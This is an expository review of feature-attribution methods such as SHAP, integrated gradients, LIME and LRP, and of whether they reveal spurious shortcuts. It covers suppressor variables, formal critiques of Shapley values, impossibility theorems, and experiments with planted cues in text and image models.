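Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, observed something similar in images. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark, always in the same position, to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. A missing watermark was therefore as informative as a visible one. The networks performed worse on test images where the watermark was equally common for both animals, which shows that they relied on it. But on pictures without the watermark, five attribution methods assigned only about the image's average importance to the area where it would have been.

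A cue can also be missing from the examples that someone checks. The "withheld" stamp appears on only 20 of the 1,000 emails, so a person who inspects 20 emails at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no stamp. If the stamp is part of the file name and the display covers only the body of the email, they won't see it no matter how many emails they open.

### An average can bury a cue that matters in a small group

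One way to avoid missing rare cues is to calculate scores for every email and average them. Suppose the model has learned to add 5 to the score $z$ when the stamp is present, with everything else unchanged. From the formula for SHAP values in a linear model, the average absolute score of a feature that is either present or absent is

$$\overline{|\phi_i|} = 2\,|w_i|\,\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is now the share of emails that contain it. This average shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes rarer, however large its weight.

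| Feature | Emails containing it | Score when present | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer | 50% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Request | 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| "Withheld" stamp | 2% | 4.90 | 0.20 |

A bar chart of the last column would show the stamp far below the other two, and many people would ignore it. But in the emails that carry it, the stamp has the highest score of all. A stamped email with neither footer nor request gets a probability of 81%, compared with 2.7% without the stamp. If all 20 stamped emails come from one client, the chart is correct for the dataset but seriously misleading for that client.

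### A high score for a feature unrelated to the label

A good model can use a feature that is unrelated to the label, called a suppressor, to subtract noise from another feature. If the suppressor gets a high score, people can mistakenly assume that it carries information about the label.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The label $z$ is either +1 or −1. One measurement contains the label plus noise $\eta$, and another contains only the same noise:

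$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Nobody can guess the label from $x_2$ alone. But with weights of 1 and −1 the noise cancels, and the model is always right:

$$1\cdot x_1 + (-1)\cdot x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right label 69% of the time. Using $x_2$ as well raises this to 100%.

Suppose the label is +1 and the noise is −3, so $x_1$ is −2 and $x_2$ is −3. Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of +3, and SHAP gives the same scores because both features average zero. These scores correctly describe how the model computed its output, −2 + 3 = 1. But $x_2$, which has no information about the label, gets the larger score and counts toward the right answer, while $x_1$, which contains the label, counts against it. The weights are no more helpful, because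 they make the two features look equally important, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes of the same example.

The noise doesn't have to be identical in both measurements. Wilming and colleagues also let it have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

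so the suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. The gradient is equal to these weights. Wilming and colleagues also worked out what happens when one removes a feature or shuffles its values among the examples. In both cases the suppressor's score is proportional to $c^2$ and to the square of its partner's noise, so it is positive whenever the noise is correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such procedures "suppressor attributors" and cites a proof that several other methods also reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

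The linear activation pattern, one of the methods Wilming and colleagues examined, gives the suppressor a value of zero. It measures how a feature varies together with the model's output, and here the output no longer contains the noise. Someone who looks only at the pattern therefore won't learn that the model needs $x_2$.

Suppose a company's email footer contains the word "legal", and the footer is equally common in privileged and other emails. A classifier uses two counts of "legal", one for the whole email and one for the footer. The footer count doesn't predict privilege on its own, but subtracting it from the total leaves the number of times the writer used the word. A good model would therefore give the footer count a negative weight. A reviewer who saw the footer highlighted might suspect a shortcut and delete the feature, which would make the model worse.

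Wilming and colleagues point out that importance methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, their term for a cue, such as a watermark, that is correlated with the label. The two call for different responses. A model that relies on the watermark may fail where the watermark is absent. A suppressor usually improves predictions, but it can also harm them. If $x_2$ comes from a device that picks up unrelated noise at a new site, subtracting $x_2$ adds noise, and accuracy in the example falls to 64%, below the 69% for $x_1$ alone.

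*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also separates what a model uses from what carries information about the label. Wilming and colleagues propose the second as a minimum requirement for importance:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The symbols on the right mean that feature $X_j$ and label $Y$ are not statistically independent. The suppressor influences the model but doesn't meet this requirement, so a scientist who sees a high score for a gene can't conclude that the gene is related to the disease without checking the data. A request for legal advice meets the requirement even in a model that ignores requests. The requirement also doesn't identify shortcuts, because a spurious footer easily meets it.

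### Formal criticisms of Shapley values

The most severe criticism of Shapley-based scores concerns the model itself, regardless of the true label. *Explainability is NOT a Game*, by Marques-Silva and Huang, presents this criticism, and *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version. The paper starts from a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant.

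Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with only two features that one can check by hand. With one particular choice of numbers, the model is:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the output of 1 in the last row. Fixing feature 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

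SHAP starts from the average output over all four rows, 0.75. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. If feature 2 is revealed first, the expected output rises to 1.25, the average of 1.5 and 1, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel, so feature 1 gets zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when revealed first and nothing when revealed second, so it gets the average, 0.25. Feature 2 therefore gets all the credit, although it makes no difference to the output in this case.

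Problems also occur when the outputs are only 0 and 1. Marques-Silva and Huang use a small decision tree with four features, which outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and changing feature 1 alone doesn't change it. Feature 1 is irrelevant under the definition, but its score is 0.172, while each of the other three scores −0.120.

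Feature 1 plays no role in setting or changing this prediction. For that reason, Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument that the signs make sense because a value of 0 for feature 1 makes an output of 1 possible and so counts against the prediction of 0.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature received a nonzero score for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature had a score larger in magnitude than a relevant one's, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature had the highest score. A function counts toward these percentages if just one of its 16 inputs is affected, so they make the problem look more frequent than it is. Counted by individual inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and had the highest score in about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*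 (2023) proves that such reversals can occur with any number of yes-or-no features.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates two objections, that the examples are artificial and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. The critics have since adopted the second. In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues now blamed the use of expected outputs as the value of a set of features, rather than Shapley values as such, because inputs that have little to do with the prediction can then change the scores. They propose giving a set the value 1 if fixing it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature table, this gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. Across 11 datasets, they report essentially no correlation between the rankings from their method and those from the SHAP software.

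That comparison shows that the two definitions disagree. SHAP is wrong only if importance means helping to guarantee the result. For an email with both the footer and the request, the new method would give the footer all the credit for the label "privileged" and the request none, because the model always applies that label when the footer is present. This would show the model's dependence on the footer more clearly than SHAP does. But it would hide that the request raises the probability from 69% to 97%, and it still wouldn't show whether the footer is a legitimate reason for the label.

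### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether users can learn from a feature's score how the model's output would change if that feature changed. Their main theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that has both completeness and linearity. They use linearity to mean that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

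The user wants to know whether the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value, and has to decide on the basis of the scores. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging a model whose output does change, and specificity is the probability of correctly clearing one whose output doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among the models considered. The theorem states that

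$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for any decision rule based on the scores. Flipping a coin achieves 50% on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than random guessing.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where completeness makes the score equal to the output at this input minus the average output. If both are 60%, the score is zero, whether the output is flat around this input or rises steeply. If the output is still 60% but the average is 20%, the score is 40 points, even if small changes to the feature have no effect. Changing how the model behaves far from the input can therefore produce any score without altering the model near it. The theorem requires a type of model flexible enough for this, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't apply to the email classifier, because linear models lack that flexibility.

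Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. To determine whether a feature mattered, they varied it by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output changed more than it did for 80% of other features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

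The image result is probably too pessimistic for someone looking for a watermark, because the experiment tested single pixels and a watermark covers many. The gradient is certain to pass the theorem's test if the changes are small enough, but this doesn't help much with a footer, which is either there or not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to answer it directly.

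### Do the scores at least describe the model?

A common defence is that importance scores are meant to describe the model, not the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) applies this distinction to the two versions of SHAP. The fill-in version is "true to the model", while the expected-prediction version, which also reflects correlations between features, is "true to the data". The paper argues that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) partly disagrees, describing the expected-prediction version as true to both. It suggests using the fill-in version in court and the expected-prediction version in a hospital.

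The defence works well against the suppressor example. The model does subtract $x_2$, so a high score for $x_2$ is correct, and the mistake is to read that score as information about the label. The defence is also correct for the footer, but it implies that a reviewer can't tell from the scores whether the footer is a good reason for the prediction.

This defence is much weaker against the formal criticisms, because they are about the model. In the two-feature table, feature 2 has no effect on the output when feature 1 is 1, yet SHAP gives feature 2 all the credit. SHAP does also describe the model's average behaviour across other inputs, but someone who asks why the model made this particular prediction may not want an average over inputs with a different value of feature 1. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is also about the model, since it concerns how the output reacts to a change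 in the input.

Different methods can also give contradictory descriptions of the same model. Bastings and colleagues show a film review containing the name "eastwood", scored by four methods for one BERT model. The name ranks highest of all the words by gradient size, lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. Each score may correctly measure what its formula defines. But a developer who suspects that the model judges films by the names in the review could not tell from these four displays whether it does.

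## Do importance methods find a shortcut planted in text?

To judge which of the four displays of the "eastwood" review to trust, we need to know how much the model relied on the name. Testing the methods therefore requires a model whose basis for its predictions is already known. Bastings and colleagues trained such models by planting shortcuts in the data, then checked whether the importance scores highlighted the shortcuts.

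### How the test works

The researchers invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that appear nowhere in the original texts. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit. To make each synthetic example, a program picked a random text from the dataset, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set the label based only on those tokens. An enthusiastic film review containing "#0" was therefore labelled negative. These examples made each training set 20% larger, so one training text in six followed the planted rule.

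The researchers planted three types of shortcut. In the single-token type, the presence of "#0" or "#1" determines the label. In the token-in-context type, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third invented token also appears. In the ordered-pair type, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the first one determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also scattered single tokens among the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

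Real cues can have this structure too. Earlier research found that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the "10", and their order matters.

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it, so the protocol includes two checks. The model must reach close to 100% accuracy on a test set in which every text contains the cue and the cue decides the label. A second model of the same type, trained only on the original data, must perform at chance on that test set, which shows that no other words predict the label. The models with planted shortcuts scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%. On ordinary test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three types, so a developer who ran only the usual test would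 hardly have noticed them.

Each importance method then ranks the tokens of every synthetic test text. Precision at $k$ measures how many of the $k$ planted tokens are among the top $k$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the test set, $\text{top}_k(x)$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked tokens of text $x$, and $\text{cue}(x)$ contains the planted ones. For a single token, $k$ is 1 and precision is simply the share of texts in which the cue comes first. Mean rank measures how far down the list one has to read to find the whole cue:

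$$\text{rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\{r : \text{cue}(x) \subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}$$

If a method ranks the two tokens of an ordered pair first and fourteenth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 14. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

### Results for BERT and an older type of model

Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The table gives precision on the short reviews. For integrated gradients, it shows the lowest and highest values across the settings they tried.

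| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29–0.81 | 0.18–0.58 | 0.10–0.71 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.68–0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

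For BERT, one of the simplest methods worked best. It scores each token by the L2 norm of its gradient, which is the gradient's overall size, and it ranked a single planted token first in 99% of the reviews. Gradient times input ranked it first in 29%, even though the model's decision depended on that token.

Small choices in how to calculate a score made a large difference. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking their overall size (the L2 norm) lowers precision for BERT from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel. A gradient of 3 and −3 has an average of zero but an L2 norm of 4.2. In another study from about the same time, which used averages, the cue ranked first in only 12% to 13% of short reviews, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this poor result to the averaging.

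The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For a single token, it was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, but 0.81 with the placeholder that BERT uses to pad short texts, when the method explained the probability rather than the raw score. The second setting would be a bad general choice, because its precision was 0.21 on the longer reviews and 0.10 for ordered pairs in the short reviews, about the same as a random ranking. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 changed little.

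LIME was more consistent, but it needed many runs of the model. It ranked BERT's single-token cue first in 67% of cases with 100 masked copies of each toxic comment, and in 98% with 1,000 copies.

The methods ranked differently on the LSTM. Gradient times input, one of the worst methods for BERT, found all the single-token cues in all three datasets. The L2 norm scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on every two-token shortcut, as expected if it usually ranked one token near the top and missed the other. For ordered pairs in the longer reviews, a reader had to go down the list to about the 50th token on average to find both.

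Gradient times input did even worse on the token-in-context shortcut in the longer reviews. Its precision was 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, compared with 161 for a random ranking. This can happen when a method gives one of the tokens a negative score and so ranks it at the bottom, even though the rule depends on it. A developer who saw only the other token would misunderstand the rule and might remove or test the wrong thing.

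Since the "eastwood" example came from a BERT model, these results favour the display that ranks the name highest, which uses the L2 norm of the gradient. But they measure how well the method finds invented tokens on average and can't prove that this model relied on this name. The L2 norm also has no sign, so even if the name matters, the developer can't tell from the score whether it makes a positive or a negative prediction more likely.

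These results date from 2021, and the models were small by current standards, with about 109 million parameters in BERT and about 5 million in the LSTM. Each result came from a single training run. The planted cues were also unusually strong, because they always determined the label and appeared in a large share of the training texts.

### Rarer and weaker cues

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted cues of varying strength in Yelp reviews and averaged BERT's SHAP values over 100 test reviews. Single-word cues had large scores compared with other words, in the direction of the planted correlation, and these scores shrank as the correlation weakened. A faithful method should behave this way, but the averages don't show how often the cue ranked first in an individual review.

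Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic cue in GPT-2, an early model of the kind that now powers chatbots. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones. The model learned the shortcut even though the names appeared in only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3%). Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name of the actor from the negative reviews. On negative reviews, the other actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%.

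The researchers then took 1,000 positive reviews in two versions, one with the planted name and one with a random name, and compared the names' importance scores. They measured separation as the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. LIME separated the names better than integrated gradients did, however often the cue had appeared in training. A developer who suspects that a model relies on actors' names could use this comparison, because it doesn't require the name to outrank every other word in the review.

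A new method did at least as well as LIME. Language models like GPT-2 contain attention heads, components that carry information from one token's position to another. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a few heads in the last layers pushed the model towards a label when the planted name appeared. Switching off such heads reduced the average loss of accuracy caused by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6. The new method adds up what these heads take from each token, and needs one run of the model, whereas LIME needed 3,000. Its scores for planted and random names were also further apart than LIME's, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. However, the researchers designed the method after studying this shortcut, and they tested no other kind of planted cue.

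### Do the findings hold for large language models?

Nobody appears to have published a full replication of the 2021 protocol on a current large language model. The closest tests use either known cues that the researchers didn't plant or planted information that isn't spurious. They support some of the earlier findings, especially the advantage of gradient size over more elaborate gradient methods, but they suggest that results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

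Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested models that detect hate speech, where words for race, gender or religion can act as cues. To find out how much a prediction depended on such a word, they replaced it with the words for other groups and recorded the change:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \Big|\,f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|$$

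Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label for a text that mentions group $g$, $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with $g$ replaced by $g'$, and $G$ is the set of groups. They then checked whether 16 variants of importance methods gave the group word a higher score when this change was larger.

Occlusion worked best for BERT, and gradient methods based on the L2 norm worked best for Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its L2 norm did considerably worse, as it had in 2021. For 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on texts mentioning race, the researchers flagged the half with the largest gradients for the group word. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the other. The method is less precise than this difference suggests, because among predictions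 with the same label and group, the correlation between the flag and the size of the change averaged only 0.19.

Asking a language model to find the biased predictions worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and changing the group affected these less than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, and changing the group shifted these by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

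The scores were also unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models. Wang and colleagues suggest that training or prompting a model to be less biased may alter the scores themselves, so that scores from different models aren't comparable.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on working out a rule from ten or more examples in the prompt. All but one of the examples fitted two rules, and the remaining example showed which rule was correct. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, while turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. The researchers counted how often each method ranked the decisive example first or among the top two. This example is a legitimate reason for the answer, so the test measures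 whether a method can find a known influence, whether or not that influence is an error.

Gradient size usually did better than gradient times input, and integrated gradients came last among the gradient methods on all six tasks, possibly because it averages over inputs between an empty baseline and the real prompt, and those intermediate inputs may no longer describe the same task. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. On three tasks about simple properties of sentences, such as whether the verb ends in "-ing", no method worked well.

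Deleting each example in turn and observing the effect gave the best results overall, but often failed to identify the decisive example. Ye and colleagues found a reason by testing the smallest model without that example. In one task, the model had to pick either the letter at a fixed position or the letter that differed from the others. Without the decisive example, it almost always picked the letter at the fixed position, so it was right in 98% of the questions where that was the correct rule and in 0.5% of the others. Deletion ranked the decisive example first in 56% of the questions in this task, compared with 92% in a task where the model's preference was weaker.

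When the model already preferred the correct rule, it may not have needed the decisive example. A low score for that example would then be correct, but the test would count it as a failure. The second check in the 2021 protocol guards against this by requiring that a model trained without the planted rule perform no better than chance.

An experiment on GPT-2's internal features suggests that attribution also has trouble detecting deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared pairs of texts that differed by a known insertion or deletion of sentiment. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, attribution scored 0.792 for finding inserted sentiment but only 0.520, close to guessing, for deleted sentiment. Such a method would likely struggle with the email classifier that treats a missing footer as evidence against privilege.

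Many evaluations of new methods for large language models remove or mask the highest-scoring words and measure how much the output changes, without using a known cue. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its gradient-based methods beat established ones on such tests in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with eight billion parameters. These tests can use ordinary texts and require no retraining. But removing words produces texts unlike those the model learned from, which may explain part of the change in output. Bastings and colleagues developed their protocol because earlier ways of judging methods, including changes in predicted probability, had led to conflicting recommendations.

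Models that write out their reasoning before answering are even harder to test. Wang and colleagues excluded them because the importance scores fell mostly on the intermediate reasoning rather than the input. A display could then highlight a sentence the model had just written, but not the input cue that led to it.

Developers can also ask such a model which information it used. Ye and colleagues found that this worked better in larger models on some tasks, but worse when the prompt contained more examples. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors in these statements. A model makes an omission error if it doesn't list information that influenced its answer, and a false attribution error if it lists information that didn't. Omissions are the greater danger for someone looking for a shortcut, because they see only the answer and the list.

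### A high rank doesn't identify an error

In all of these tests, the researchers know what the shortcut is, which a developer usually doesn't. In the 2021 protocol, a program is given the planted tokens and looks up their position in the ranking. A developer sees only the ranking and has to decide which words are suspicious. That would be easy for a token like "#0", which doesn't belong in a film review, but much harder for a word like "privileged" from an email footer.

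A precision of 0.99 also doesn't depend on the cue being spurious, because a planted phrase that was a good reason for the label could have given the same result. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on shortcuts, doesn't make this distinction. It calculates integrated gradients for each text and treats the highest-scoring words as the shortcut words. If a model had correctly learned to use requests for legal advice, this rule would label the request a shortcut.

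Eshuijs and colleagues also looked at ordinary film reviews without planted names. Their method highlighted words such as "good" about as often as LIME did, and was better at picking out the rating "4/10". They call the rating a known shortcut, which makes sense if the model is supposed to judge the reviewer's prose, but if the task is only to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, "4/10" may be the best evidence in the text.

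## Do they find one planted in images, and do they raise false alarms?

Importance methods gained much of their reputation for exposing shortcuts from a case in which nobody had planted the cue in the photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both recognised horses very accurately in the usual tests.

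The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the model. Each unit divides its score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a score of 8, they receive 6 and 2. In the end every pixel $p$ has a score $R_p$, and the scores add up to the output:

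$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For photographs of horses, the network's heatmap covered the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap lay mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this kind of tag, which nobody had noticed before.

Cutting the tag out of the pictures weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

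They also wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that nobody has to inspect thousands one by one. With it, they found a shortcut in the neural network too. The network needed square inputs, so software padded the borders of pictures that weren't square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the kind of padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

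In these cases, heatmaps led people to real shortcuts. But we can't learn from a few successes how often the methods miss a cue or highlight a mark that the model ignores. Researchers have planted cues in images to measure both rates, as Bastings and colleagues did in text.

### How much importance falls on the cue?

A planted watermark is useful for a test only if the model relies on it. A watermarked picture of a bird still shows the bird, so the model might use either the bird or the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test that placed dogs and birds in front of backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. The test counted it as a mistake when an explanation marked the animal as important, but a model trained on those pictures was also accurate when given only the animal.

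The researchers, from MIT and Microsoft, avoided the problem by making the original content useless. A program keeps each picture's label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the bird gives no information about them. The program then alters every picture that has one of the two new labels and leaves the others unchanged. A model with nearly perfect accuracy must be using the alteration.

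The team collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species and trained 100 networks, each on a pair of easily confused species. The alterations were a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness and colour. Seventy of the networks classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. With 200 test pictures per pair, a network that ignored the alteration would have practically no chance of scoring that high.

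To score a heatmap, the researchers calculated the altered region's share of all the importance in the picture. With $s_i$ for the score of pixel $i$, $D$ for the number of pixels and $F$ for the altered region, the share is

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

For these networks, close to 100% of the importance should fall on the altered region. None of the five methods, which included gradients, LIME and SHAP, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, where random scores would give about 40%. Pixels in the altered region therefore received, on average, about 3.3 times as much importance as the others. A developer might well notice that difference, but nearly a third of the importance fell on pixels that carried no information about the label.

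Zhou and colleagues consider importance outside the region misleading. This seems right for a watermark but less clear for blur or brightness. To tell whether a patch is unusually bright, a network may compare it with the rest of the picture. It would then be using the rest as a suppressor, so importance there might not be misleading.

Bild's press summary of the study, *You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, reported that most methods struggled to reach the 50% expected by chance. Random highlighting gives a region a share of the importance equal to its share of the picture's area, so the 50% baseline applies only if the altered region covers half the picture.

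The measure also allows for networks that treat a missing cue as evidence. If pictures with one label have a watermark at the top and pictures with the other label have one at the bottom, Zhou and colleagues count importance at either edge as correct.

A model can reach high accuracy without using every planted cue. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on synthetic pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both counted as the right features. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A method that correctly ignored the central objects would have lost points in a test that counted both as features the network used. *AttributionLab* avoids this by designing the network as well as the data, but acknowledges that tests on designed networks alone might be biased.

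### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Another way to confirm that a model relies on a cue is to add the cue to pictures and see whether the answers change. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

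To measure reliance, the researchers took pictures without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class $j$, and added the cue. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that the model then assigned to $j$:

$$\text{SC} = P\big[f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

If the tag changes the model's answer to "before puberty" for 90 of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and all classes.

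They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1. The researchers described scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

For a known cue, they compared the spurious model's heatmap of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, so a high score is good. To measure false alarms, they made the same comparison for the normal model, where a high score is bad because that model ignores the cue. A second false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps of the same picture containing the cue.

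The measure for an unknown cue compares the two models' heatmaps of pictures without the cue. It represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at pictures that lack it. If the heatmaps are nearly identical, they give the developer no warning. The table gives the results for the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation computes a variant of the gradient by discarding negative signals on the way back through the network.

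| Pictures | Method | Known cue | False alarm, compared with ideal map | False alarm, compared with spurious model | Unknown cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
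| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

All four methods highlighted the tag to some extent when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. For dogs, the gradient heatmaps were closer to the ideal map for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Where the methods distinguished the models best, the gap was only about 0.2. So a developer who sees a highlighted tag can't be confident that the model uses it.

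The methods did much worse on the blurred background. The scores for a known cue were between 0.13 and 0.35, so the heatmaps barely resembled the ideal map even though the model relied on the blur. These figures are uncertain because the appendix also gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, without explaining the difference.

### Does this show that the methods miss unknown cues?

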